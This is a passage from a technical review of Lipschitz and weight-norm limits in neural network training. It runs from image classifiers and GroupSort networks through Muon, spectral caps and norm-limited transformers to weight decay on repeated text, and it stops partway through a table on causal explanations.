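The networks can represent the same decision boundaries at every limit, so the 25-point difference in accuracy between limits of 1 and 128 must come from the loss and its effect on training. The unconstrained network had a different architecture, so the remaining 4 points may have other causes. Because Chiron and colleagues report test accuracy but not training accuracy, the table does not show how the generalisation gap changed.

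The network with a limit of 1 was underconfident. It was right 63% of the time, but its average confidence was 40%. Chiron and colleagues explain that if the true class probabilities change sharply over a short distance, a function with a low Lipschitz constant can only produce a smoothed version of them. Multiplying the finished network's scores by about 1.85 gave the best calibration, but this cannot change its accuracy. Among networks trained with different limits, a limit of about 32 gave the best calibration. This is much larger than 1.85 because the limit used in training also affects which features the network learns.

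Certified accuracy was higher with a limit of 4 than with the tightest limit, 1. Only correctly classified images count towards certified accuracy, and the network with a limit of 1 misclassified too many.

### Setting the limit by calibration

Chiron and colleagues use calibration to set the Lipschitz limit automatically. After each epoch, their method finds the number T that would minimise the loss on held-out images if the network's scores were divided by it. It then divides the limit by T. The limit therefore falls when the network is overconfident (T above 1) and rises when it is underconfident (T below 1). For example, if T is 1.25, a limit of 40 becomes 32.

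On CIFAR-10 the limit settled at about 34.7, with a spread of less than 3% for starting values between 0.01 and 10. The resulting networks had a test accuracy of 86.6% and an average calibration error of 0.8 points, compared with 1.6 for the best fixed limit. Networks with a limit of 128 were more accurate, so the calibrated limit does not minimise test error. The calibrated limit also depends on the architecture, data augmentation and optimiser. The proof that such a limit exists assumes that the trained network changes smoothly with the limit.

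The calibrated limit fell with the size of the training set, from 34.7 with 50,000 images to 12.9 with 5,000 and 5.2 with 1,000. This may be because networks trained on fewer images make more mistakes on new ones, so their confidence has to be lower to match their accuracy. Chiron and colleagues attribute the fall to a simpler task, which is less likely because the task was the same ten-class problem each time.

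### The sine curve

In 2018, Gouk and colleagues described an experiment that seems to show the third cause, a failure of the optimiser. They sampled 1,000 points between −5 and 5 from the curve sin x + cos(19x)/5, a slow wave with a small, fast ripple, and trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each under a range of limits. Under intermediate limits, the networks learned the slow wave but not the ripple. With every layer limited to 1, the networks failed to fit even the slow wave, whichever of the three operator norms the limit used. Since sin x is itself 1-Lipschitz, Gouk and colleagues presumed that the dynamics of optimisation caused the failure.

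If the hidden units were ReLUs, as in the paper's image networks, this explanation is incomplete. The slope of a ReLU network with one input and one output is a sum over paths of active units, where each path contributes the product of its weights. The steepest rise is at most the sum of the positive products, and the steepest fall is at most the total size of the negative ones. When every layer has a 1-norm or infinity-norm limit of 1, the absolute values of all the products add up to at most 1. The steepest rise and steepest fall therefore add up to at most 1, but for sin x they add up to 2. A permitted network could at best follow a flattened wave with half the slope, so the first cause accounts for part of the failure.

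The results with a limit of 2 are better evidence of an optimisation problem. Gouk and colleagues saw clearly different fits under the 1-norm and the infinity-norm, and pointed out that the two limits permit different weights. But for ReLU networks with one input and one output, the two limits permit exactly the same functions. Rescaling the hidden units one at a time turns any network that satisfies one set of limits into an equivalent network that satisfies the other, so the difference in fit must come from training.

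Optimisation probably also explains why the image networks of Bietti and colleagues barely learned when the final spectral limit applied from the start.

### Gradient attenuation

During training, the gradient passes backwards through the network. Each layer multiplies it by the transposed weight matrix, and each inactive ReLU sets its part of the gradient to zero. With a spectral limit of 1 on every layer, the gradient can never grow longer, and it shrinks when part of it reaches inactive units. If it is spread evenly over the units of each layer and half of them are inactive, its length is multiplied by 0.71 at each layer, leaving 3% after ten layers. The slope of the network's output shrinks in the same way, so it stays below the maximum that the limit allows.

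Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, considered networks in which every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, and each activation function acts on one unit at a time, never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They proved that such a network must be linear if its slope has magnitude 1 almost everywhere. A ReLU network under these limits cannot represent even the absolute value |x|, because a slope of magnitude 1 requires every unit that affects the output to be active, and the network is then linear. Looser limits let the network represent |x|, but its guaranteed Lipschitz bound then exceeds the function's actual Lipschitz constant of 1.

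Anil and colleagues saw the effect in MNIST classifiers with a Lipschitz limit of 10 for the whole network. The ReLU network's steepest slope at the training images was closer to 8, so it did not use the full slope the limit allowed. Tighter limits also kept more units active. In the most extreme case, about 10% of the units were active for every training image and so added no nonlinearity. In a network without limits, almost no unit was active for more than 40% of the images.

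The first remedy is GroupSort, an activation function that divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, a GroupSort network can represent |x| under a spectral limit of 1. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting puts the larger value second, and the output layer subtracts the first value from the second and divides the difference by √2.

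The second remedy is to make the weight matrices orthonormal, so that all their singular values equal 1. An ordinary spectral limit applies only to the largest singular value, so the gradient can still shrink in the other directions. Anil and colleagues used an iterative method by Björck and Bowie that moves a matrix towards the nearest orthonormal one. Two or three rounds per training step were enough, and they used 15 or more at the end to enforce the limit tightly.

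One experiment tested both remedies, orthonormal weights and GroupSort, by training 1-Lipschitz networks to maximise the difference between their average outputs on two sets of images. The largest difference any 1-Lipschitz function can achieve is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, so a higher result means the network makes fuller use of its limit. For real and generated MNIST digits, a ReLU network reached 0.95 with ordinary spectral limits and 1.40 with orthonormal weights. A network using GroupSort with groups of two reached 1.36 and 2.16 respectively.

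Orthonormal matrices also satisfy the ordinary spectral limit, so the first ReLU network could have reached 1.40 too. It fell short because training failed to find suitable weights. The stricter limit improved the fit by making such weights easier to find.

*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to convolutions with a formula that produces orthogonal convolutional layers. But layers that are only close to orthogonal do not always fit the training data well. In the MNIST comparison by Kuang and colleagues, Almost-Orthogonal Layers had the highest training loss of the six methods at every limit. At a limit of 10 for the whole network, their loss was 0.0166, 54 times that of Convex Potential Layers.

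### The cost in width and depth

Large enough norm-limited networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output if they have suitable activation functions or shortcuts. Anil and colleagues proved this for GroupSort networks in which every layer after the first has an infinity-norm of 1. They left open whether the result also holds when every layer has a spectral-norm limit.

ReLUs can also work if the network has suitable shortcuts. For example, a Convex Potential Layer with a single weight of 1 and no offset computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that a class of 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function of d inputs with a hidden width of d + 3. At that width, the depth has to grow with the required accuracy, and the result does not guarantee that training finds the right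 weights.

To measure the effect of depth in practice, Anil and colleagues trained networks with spectral limits on pairs of distributions for which the best 1-Lipschitz function is a cone and the highest possible score is 1. FullSort is GroupSort with the whole layer in one group.

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
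| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| GroupSort, pairs | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 512 inputs, four more layers added 0.16 for sorted pairs but only 0.03 for ReLUs. FullSort needed no extra depth here, but it is particularly well suited to cones. Anil and colleagues found it harder to train on other tasks.

The lost flexibility can help when the data contain noise. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) compares GroupSort with unconstrained ReLU networks on 1-Lipschitz target functions. The ReLU networks were slightly more accurate without noise, but they overfitted noisy data and were then less accurate than the GroupSort networks. Their Lipschitz constant in the noisy case was close to 2.7.

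### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A further result concerns the number of adjustable parameters, whatever the architecture. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered n training examples with d-dimensional inputs and noisy labels. They proved that if a function with p parameters fits the examples to below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least of order

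√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far below the noise level the fit is. With a hundredth as many parameters, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant is ten times higher. Keeping it at a fixed moderate value takes about nd parameters, although n parameters are generally enough to fit n labels without any limit.

The proof starts with a single function chosen before the labels are known. It assumes the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which any function with a small Lipschitz constant L is almost constant over most of the data. The chance that such a function matches n random labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p bounded parameters behaves roughly like a list of eᵖ functions, so the chance that any of them matches the labels is small unless p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law, that L must be at least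 about √(nd/p).

The bound is nearly the best possible. If the inputs are well separated, we can add together small bumps, one at each training point, with height equal to that point's label. The resulting function fits every label with a moderate Lipschitz constant and uses n(d + 1) parameters.

If 10% of labels of +1 and −1 are flipped at random, the noise level, measured as mean squared error, is 0.36, and the network can get a lower training error only by memorising some of the flips. A Lipschitz limit that prevents this raises training error but need not raise test error, because memorising flips doesn't help with new examples. Because of its noise assumption, the law gives no minimum size for a network that only has to fit the underlying pattern.

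Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, but stressed that the comparison was highly speculative. If the images effectively have 15 to 150 dimensions, a smooth fit would need 1 to 10 million parameters under the law. In the experiments, accuracy on adversarially altered digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. The comparison is loose because the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, while the experiments measured accuracy on altered test images.

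*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the condition on the inputs and obtains a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for neural networks. It also shows that for some data the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order n^(1/d), however many parameters the function has, because points in a bounded space get closer together as their number grows. For 10,000 points in two dimensions, n^(1/d) is 100, but for 50,000 images with 3,072 inputs each, it is only 1.004.

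Later work has extended the law to other losses and distributions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension by Das and colleagues to a family of losses that includes common classification losses. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves the original √(nd/p) rate for data whose tails are too heavy for isoperimetry, under an extra condition on the capacity of the set of functions. For a broader class of such data, Bubeck and Sellke had expected only n√d/p, which is weaker by a factor of √d when p = nd.

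### How the choice of norm affects the fit

The same Lipschitz limit can allow a good fit when distance is measured in one norm and prevent it in another. Suppose two CIFAR-sized images of different classes differ by 0.1 in each of their 3,072 input values. They are 5.54 apart in the Euclidean norm and 0.1 apart in the infinity-norm. If a network outputs a single score and has a Lipschitz limit of 1, the Euclidean limit allows scores of ±2.77, for a lowest possible average logistic loss of 0.061. The infinity-norm limit allows only ±0.05, for a lowest possible loss of 0.668. If the images differed in only one value, both limits would allow the same scores. An infinity-norm limit therefore makes it especially hard to use small differences spread over many pixels.

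The cap on the whole network can also depend on its width if one layer's output is measured in a different norm from the next layer's input. Xu, Li and Lu (2026), in *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I*, analyse operator norms that measure a layer's input and output differently. If each layer's input is measured in the 1-norm and its output in the 2-norm, the bound grows by a factor of up to √w at each junction between layers of width w, or 32 for 1,024 units. Xu and colleagues avoid this by averaging over units instead of summing. They study the size of weight updates rather than limits on the weights, so they do not measure how much harder such limits make the training data to fit.

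The norm can also be learned. On MNIST, Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They required each network to be 1-Lipschitz after a learned linear change of coordinates. Such a network can stretch some Euclidean distances because the new coordinates give some directions less weight than others.

Even so, most designs did no better than principal component analysis, the best linear method, whose training error was 17.24 thousandths with 32 numbers per image. Networks with sorted pairs also reached 17.24, although their activation function avoids the ReLU's limitation. The network with paired cosine and sine outputs had a lower error of 13.28. All the networks could learn their own coordinates, so the learned norm alone does not explain why this network did better.

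## Norm limits in transformer training

Most of the experiments so far limited the weights of image classifiers. Language models are usually transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or parts of words), hold one vector for each token and predict the next token. Attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, alternate with MLP blocks, small fully connected networks that process each token separately. Limiting every weight matrix does not give a standard transformer a finite Lipschitz constant, so its design has to change first.

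### Attention, shortcuts and normalisation

An attention block multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

An attention score multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so the slope of the output with respect to the input has no upper limit. Suppose there are two tokens, each a single number, and every weight is 1. If the first token is 0 and the second is t, the output at the first token is t/2. The slope of this output with respect to the first token is 1/2 + t²/4, which is 25.5 for t = 10 and 2,500.5 for t = 100.

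In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed several parts of the transformer so that limits on the weights would give a finite Lipschitz bound. Two of the changes, to attention and to the residual connections, come from a 2024 paper by Large and colleagues.

- **Attention.** They divided the scores by d, the length of the query vector, instead of the usual √d. Attention is then 1-Lipschitz as long as queries, keys and values have an RMS norm (Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries) of at most 1. They also divided the output by 3, because the same input enters as query, key and value.
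- **Residual connections.** They replaced x + g(x) with (23/24)x + (1/24)g(x), which is 1-Lipschitz if g is. With 24 ordinary connections, the bound would reach 16.8 million.
- **Normalisation.** They removed layer normalisation everywhere, because its Lipschitz constant can be very large, as described earlier.
- **Activation function.** They replaced the squared ReLU, whose slope grows without limit, with a smooth function called GeLU, divided by its steepest slope of 1.1289.

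Without normalisation, activations can grow, and attention is then no longer 1-Lipschitz. Newhouse and colleagues proved that attention's Lipschitz constant is at most the larger of 1 and ‖v‖ × max(‖q‖, ‖k‖), where ‖v‖, ‖q‖ and ‖k‖ are the largest RMS norms of any value, query and key. They therefore bound the network's Lipschitz constant in two passes. The first uses the weight norms to bound the activations at every layer, and the second uses those activation bounds to bound the Lipschitz constant.

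### Why Muon turns weight decay into a limit

The optimiser determines how far a single step can push a weight norm. Muon, introduced in 2024, keeps a running average of the gradients for each weight matrix and sets all the singular values of that average to about 1, without changing their directions. The update is this matrix times the learning rate η, so its spectral norm is about η however large the gradient is. Weight decay at rate λ also multiplies the old weights by 1 − λη at each step. The new norm therefore satisfies

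‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − λη)‖W‖ + η.

The decay exactly cancels the largest possible growth at the norm w that satisfies w = (1 − λη)w + η, which gives w = 1/λ. If η is at most 1/λ, weights that start below this norm never exceed it. If they start above it, the excess is multiplied by at most 1 − λη at every step. With λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, for example, a norm of 4 falls to at most about 2.01 after 100 steps, close to the limit of 2.

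AdamW, the usual alternative, rescales the update of each weight separately, so each entry of the update is roughly η or less in size. The spectral norm of the update can still be large. If all the entries of a 1,024-by-1,024 update equal η, its spectral norm is 1,024η. The same equilibrium argument gives a limit of about 1/λ for each weight and about 1,024/λ for the spectral norm. With a weight decay of 0.1, a common default, the spectral limit is 10 for Muon and 10,240 for AdamW.

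Chen, Li and Liu (2025) proved a stronger result in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*. Under certain conditions, including gradient noise that tends to zero, Muon with weight decay converges to a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for minimising the loss subject to ‖W‖ ≤ 1/λ. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with λ = 2, the singular values that started above the limit of 0.5 fell below it within about 400 steps and stayed there. The limit also held in language models with 100 and 300 million parameters.

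Muon with weight decay is also a form of the conditional-gradient method described earlier. If O is the matrix Muon computes, the step (1 − λη)W − ηO equals (1 − λη)W + λη(−O/λ). This is a weighted average of the old weights W and the matrix −O/λ, whose singular values are all 1/λ. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) credits this connection to Sfyraki and Wang (2025).

In ordinary training the norm may stay far below 1/λ, because it reaches that value only if the updates keep pointing in the same direction. If each update is at right angles to the current weights, the squared lengths add, and the typical singular value settles near √(η/(2λ)). With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, this is about 0.32, compared with a limit of 10. So a proof that Muon obeys a spectral limit does not show that the limit affects the trained network.

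### Seven ways to restrict the weights

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven methods. The table shows the effect of one step of each on a matrix with singular values 2.10, 2.05 and 1.00, under a limit of 2. Both kinds of decay remove 5% in this example.

| Method | New singular values | Held the norm to a preset limit with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2.00, 1.95, 0.95 | Yes, at 1/λ |
| Spectral weight decay | 2.00, 2.05, 1.00 | No |
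| Spectral normalisation | 2.00, 1.95, 0.95 | Yes |
| Stiefel projection | 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 | Yes |
| Spectral hammer | 2.00, 2.05, 1.00 | No |
| Spectral hard cap | 2.00, 2.00, 1.00 | Yes |
| Spectral soft cap | 2.00, 1.96, 1.00 | Yes |

Spectral normalisation is the radial projection described in earlier sections. The hard cap approximates the orthogonal projection, and the Stiefel projection pushes every singular value to the same number. The spectral hammer sets only the largest singular value to the limit, so in the example the second singular value still exceeds it. The hammer suits AdamW better than Muon because AdamW's updates tend to be concentrated in a few directions, while a Muon update can raise many singular values at once.

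The spectral soft cap uses polynomials to avoid a singular value decomposition. It first replaces the matrix W with W − αWWᵀW, which keeps the same singular directions and changes each singular value x to x − αx³. A second step changes each resulting value y to y + αy³. The two steps nearly cancel for small singular values, so the cap mainly shrinks large ones. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls by 2.7%, while a value of 0.2 falls by 0.005%.

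At each step, the program calculates the smallest cap strength α that cancels the growth a Muon update could cause, so the cap weakens as the learning rate falls. Newhouse and colleagues proved that this keeps the spectral norm within the limit. They have no such guarantee for AdamW, whose updates have no known spectral norm. The hard cap's approximation error does not shrink with the learning rate, so it can accumulate late in training.

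### The 2,400-run sweep

Newhouse and colleagues compared these methods by training about 1,600 small MLPs on CIFAR-10 and 800 transformers on Shakespeare's text, varying the optimiser, the method, its strength and the learning rate. Muon reached lower validation losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW on both tasks. Weight decay and spectral normalisation both worked better with Muon.

Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Muon, spectral normalisation and the two caps gave the lowest loss for a given bound. They were also the only methods to come within 1 point of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay, while the others came within 4 points. With AdamW, only the spectral hammer was competitive.

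The comparison keeps the best validation loss in each range of Lipschitz bounds, which favours lucky runs. On CIFAR-10, Muon had 928 runs and AdamW had 682, so Muon also had more chances to get a lucky run. But Muon's advantage appeared on both tasks, so luck is less likely to explain it than to explain the small differences between the best methods.

Two of the CIFAR-10 networks had the same accuracy, about 45%, but the bound was 15.2 for Muon with the soft cap and 7,618.8 for AdamW with weight decay. On 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under adversarial changes. The two networks differed in both optimiser and constraint, so the effect of the limit alone is unknown.

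The Shakespeare transformers had 2 million parameters. One with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of the validation characters correctly, with a loss of 1.29. A bound just above 6 gave the best loss, 1.20. A public baseline with no Lipschitz limit had a loss of 1.47, although it was larger and trained for 5,000 steps rather than 2,000. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that this baseline was poorly tuned, and it used a different optimizer, AdamW, so the difference is weak evidence that the limit improved the loss.

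Newhouse and colleagues report no training accuracy or training loss for these or any other runs, so the generalisation gap cannot be calculated from their results. The Shakespeare transformers processed about 33 million characters from a text of about 1 million, which is about 30 passes and enough for a small network to start memorising the text. Without the training loss, we cannot tell whether a lower validation loss came from a smaller gap or from a better fit to the training data.

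### The cost at 145 million parameters

The larger experiment started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. In the table, accuracy is the share of tokens in unseen internet text that the model predicted correctly. The largest activation is the largest number inside the network on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

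| Limit on each weight norm | Method | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Speedrun baseline | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| 1 | Spectral normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| 8 | Hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
| 8 | Soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
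| 8 | Spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
| 16 | Spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

A bound of 10 reduced accuracy by 18.2 points. The only network with norm limits in the table that matched the baseline needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much text.

The norm limits replaced the usual stabilisers. The modified transformer had no layer normalisation, and it trained stably with the limits but diverged without them. Spectral normalisation enforced the limit only approximately because it used just two rounds of the power method. In practice, the norms exceeded the stated limit by around 10%.

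### How loose the bound of 10²⁶⁴ is

Most of the exponent in the network's Lipschitz bound comes from attention. With every weight norm at 16, an MLP block has a Lipschitz bound of 16²/1.1289, or 227. With its residual connection, the block multiplies the bound for the whole network by 23/24 + 227/24, or 10.4. Twelve such blocks contribute a factor of only about 10¹².

The bound for attention, by contrast, grows with the square of the activation bound, which grows at every layer. By the same rules, the activations could reach an RMS norm of about 10²⁰ by the last layer, but the largest activation entry that Newhouse and colleagues measured was 160. If the activations had an RMS norm of 1 throughout, the formulas would give a bound of roughly 10⁵³ instead of 10²⁶⁴. The measured activations are therefore good evidence that the bound is extremely loose, at least for ordinary text.

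The largest activations do not measure the Lipschitz constant, since a function can have small outputs and steep slopes. Measuring the slopes at real inputs, as Khromov and Singh did for image networks, would be more direct. Comparison with the baseline's largest activation of 148,480 also overstates the effect of the limits. A second baseline without weight limits had a largest activation of 1,464 and an accuracy of 37.4%, so much of the reduction can come from other changes to the network or its training.

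The bounds also differ from those in an earlier version of the work, Newhouse's thesis *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (2025), completed two months before. Between the two versions, the bound fell from 4 to 2 for a transformer with 60% accuracy, from 600 to 10 for one with 21%, and from 10²⁷⁴ to 10²⁶⁴ for one with 39.4%.

### Clipping the updates

Several methods from 2026 limit the updates instead of the weights. Muon gives every direction in an update the same strength, including directions that may contain mostly noise. *MuCon* (2026) lowers only the singular values above a threshold. An update with singular values 3, 1 and 0.1 becomes 1, 1 and 1 under Muon, but 1, 1 and 0.1 under clipping at 1. *Musec* (2026) uses a smooth version of this clipping that needs only matrix multiplications. With a threshold of 1, it replaces each singular value x with x/√(x² + 1), so the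 values in the same example become 0.95, 0.71 and 0.10.

Clipping the updates also limits the weights if training includes weight decay. By the equilibrium argument, updates with a spectral norm of at most cη keep the weights' spectral norm at or below c/λ. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) proves that clipping with weight decay is a conditional-gradient method under a spectral limit. Clipping therefore gives AdamW a spectral limit similar to Muon's. In tests on language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, clipping lowered the validation loss for AdamW and several other optimisers, and also produced smaller weight norms.

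Clipping also removes sudden spikes from the updates, so a lower validation loss alongside smaller norms does not show that the smaller norms caused it. *Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints* describes a related problem early in training, when the largest singular value grows much faster than the others in the attention output matrices and the second matrices of the MLP blocks. Controlling only those matrices, and only early on, sped up training with both Muon and AdamW.

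### Fixing the norm instead of limiting it

Other recent methods hold a norm at a fixed value, which keeps the weights on a curved surface, or manifold, such as the sphere formed by matrices with the same Frobenius norm. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) fixed the Frobenius norms of both the weights and the updates. By their measure of speed-up, Muon with this method (MuonH) reached the same loss as training with weight decay using the equivalent of 20–30% fewer tokens, on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

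They explain this by the effective learning rate described earlier. In a network with normalisation layers, the size of an update relative to the weights determines how fast the weights turn. Weight decay controls this speed indirectly by setting the norm at which the weights settle. By the formula above, ten times as much weight decay makes the weights turn about 3.2 times as fast. Fixing the norms of both the weights and the updates sets the speed directly from the first step.

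The advantage of norm limits over weight decay depends on how well the weight decay was tuned. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), MuonH reached a validation loss of 2.475 on 10.4 billion tokens, compared with 2.479 for Muon with the best weight decay and 2.500 with four times that amount. MuonH's main benefit here was that it left one fewer setting to tune.

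*Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the value of a fixed weight norm matters. In a standard transformer with 600 million parameters, perplexity stayed between 15.296 and 15.329 when the fixed Frobenius norm was increased fivefold. The learned gains of the normalisation layers shrank as the weights grew, which cancelled much of the change. In a 330-million-parameter model without those gains, fixing the norms mattered more. The best validation loss was 2.739 with a fixed spectral norm, 2.758 with a fixed Frobenius norm and 2.813 with Muon, which diverged at the highest learning rate.

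In *Muown*, Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) examined how the rows of a weight matrix affect its spectral norm. The norm can grow because the rows get longer or because they line up. Four rows of length 2 give a spectral norm of 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are parallel. Under Muon without weight decay, the growth came mainly from longer rows. *Muown* treats the row lengths as separate variables with their own updates, which stopped the growth and made training less sensitive to weight decay and the learning rate.

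*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these ideas on language models with up to 3.1 billion parameters. Its basic method stores each row as a unit vector and a separate learned length. The table shows the validation loss on web text.

| Method | 360 million | 1.3 billion | 3.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, tuned | 2.475 | 2.197 | 2.036 |
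| MuonH | 2.469 | 2.191 | 2.031 |
| Separate row directions and lengths | 2.462 | 2.184 | 2.024 |
| The same, with orthogonal rows in blocks of 32 | 2.467 | 2.186 | 2.025 |

The third method does not restrict the functions the network can represent, because a length times a direction can produce any row. Its lower loss must therefore come from better optimisation. Requiring the rows to be orthogonal does restrict these functions, and it slightly raised the loss. Ordinary weight normalisation also separates length from direction, but it recovered less than half of the improvement over Muon, so the details of the update matter too.

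A stricter approach, manifold Muon, keeps all the singular values of a matrix at 1. In Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds*, a small MLP trained this way for three epochs on CIFAR-10 had higher training and test accuracy than one trained with AdamW. The better training fit could explain the higher test accuracy without a smaller generalisation gap. In the language models of Hu and colleagues, manifold Muon had a higher loss than the row method, by 0.036 at 360 million parameters and 0.028 at 1.3 billion.

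### When each text appears only once

Large language models usually train on most of their text only once. Before an update, the network has not seen the next batch, so its average loss on that batch is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new text from the same source. The running training loss and the validation loss are therefore nearly equal, and a norm limit has almost no gap to remove. The limit can still lower the validation loss by making optimisation faster or more stable, but it can also raise it by excluding useful functions.

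Newhouse and colleagues trained their 145-million-parameter transformers on at most 2.8 billion tokens from a collection of about 10 billion, so they did not need to repeat any. The accuracy of 21.2% under the tightest limit therefore reflects a poor fit, not overfitting. Similarly, when clipping or fixed norms lower the loss in single-pass training, they do so by improving optimisation. These results are not evidence for the capacity bounds, which concern the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones.

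### Strong weight decay on repeated text

The generalisation gap returns when text is scarce and training has to repeat it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, validation loss eventually rose as they added epochs or parameters, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

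They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. With these settings, larger models always had lower loss, and extrapolating the trend gave a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained 300-million-parameter models gave an estimated limit of 3.34, or 3.27 when each model had less weight decay and more epochs. Strong decay was therefore best for a single model but not for models whose outputs were averaged, apparently because averaging offsets some of the overfitting.

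Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, separated the cost of strong decay from its benefit. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. The simplest formula they fitted to the validation loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass. The first three terms predict the loss as if every repeated token were new. The last is a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the data.

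Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, which allows about 3.3 times as many repeats for the same penalty. But it raised the loss at every compute budget when the model saw each text only once. Norm-limited image classifiers show the same trade-off. Tests with weight decays from 0.1 to 3.0 followed the same pattern, so the best value depended on how scarce the data were.

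Lovelace and colleagues then used a more detailed version of the formula to choose a model size and number of epochs for each weight decay, and trained the resulting models.

| Different tokens | Compute (operations) | Decay 0.1: parameters, epochs | Perplexity | Decay 1.0: parameters, epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 350 million, 6 | 23.38 | 350 million, 6 | 22.93 |
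| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 700 million, 5 | 22.91 | 550 million, 6 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 3 billion, 2 | 23.13 | 1 billion, 6 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million, 5 | 18.52 | 830 million, 4 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 billion, 2 | 18.16 | 2.5 billion, 4 | 16.63 |

Strong decay helped most with the largest compute budgets, as the formula predicted. Only the first row compares models of the same size after the same number of epochs, and there the difference was just 0.45. In the other rows, part of the difference comes from the choice of model size and number of epochs, although stronger decay made more repetition worthwhile.

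The penalty term P compares the validation loss after repetition with the predicted validation loss on new text. It does not use the training loss, so it does not measure the generalisation gap. Weight decay also affects how fast the weights change direction, and Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so some of the reduction in P could come from this effect on optimisation. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that batch size substantially changed the best loss achievable on repeated text. The same work improved results further by using one matrix for both the input and output embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and applying weight decay to it.

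In these experiments, Kim and colleagues tested weight decay rather than a hard norm limit. They used AdamW, with which a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix can reach a spectral norm of about 310 even at a decay of 3.2. With Muon, the same decay would limit the norm to 0.31. Repeating the 200-million-token experiment with Muon, and recording training loss as well as validation loss, would test whether a hard spectral limit reduces overfitting when training text is scarce.

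## Whether smaller norms cause the smaller gap

A norm limit often shrinks the generalisation gap. The causal claim is that it does so by leaving training a smaller set of functions to choose from, as the capacity bounds suggest. But a limit also changes the course of training, so there are at least three rival explanations:

- The limit may keep the network from fitting the last training examples. Training error then rises, and the gap falls even if test error stays the same.
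- The limit may act like early stopping, by slowing training so much that the finished network resembles one from an earlier point in an ordinary run.
- In a network with normalisation layers, the limit may act like a higher learning rate, as described earlier.

Comparing networks at equal training error helps to separate these explanations, because any difference in the gap is then a difference in test error.

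| Explanation | Prediction at equal training error |
|---|---|
| Smaller set of functions | The limited network has a lower test error than networks with larger norms |
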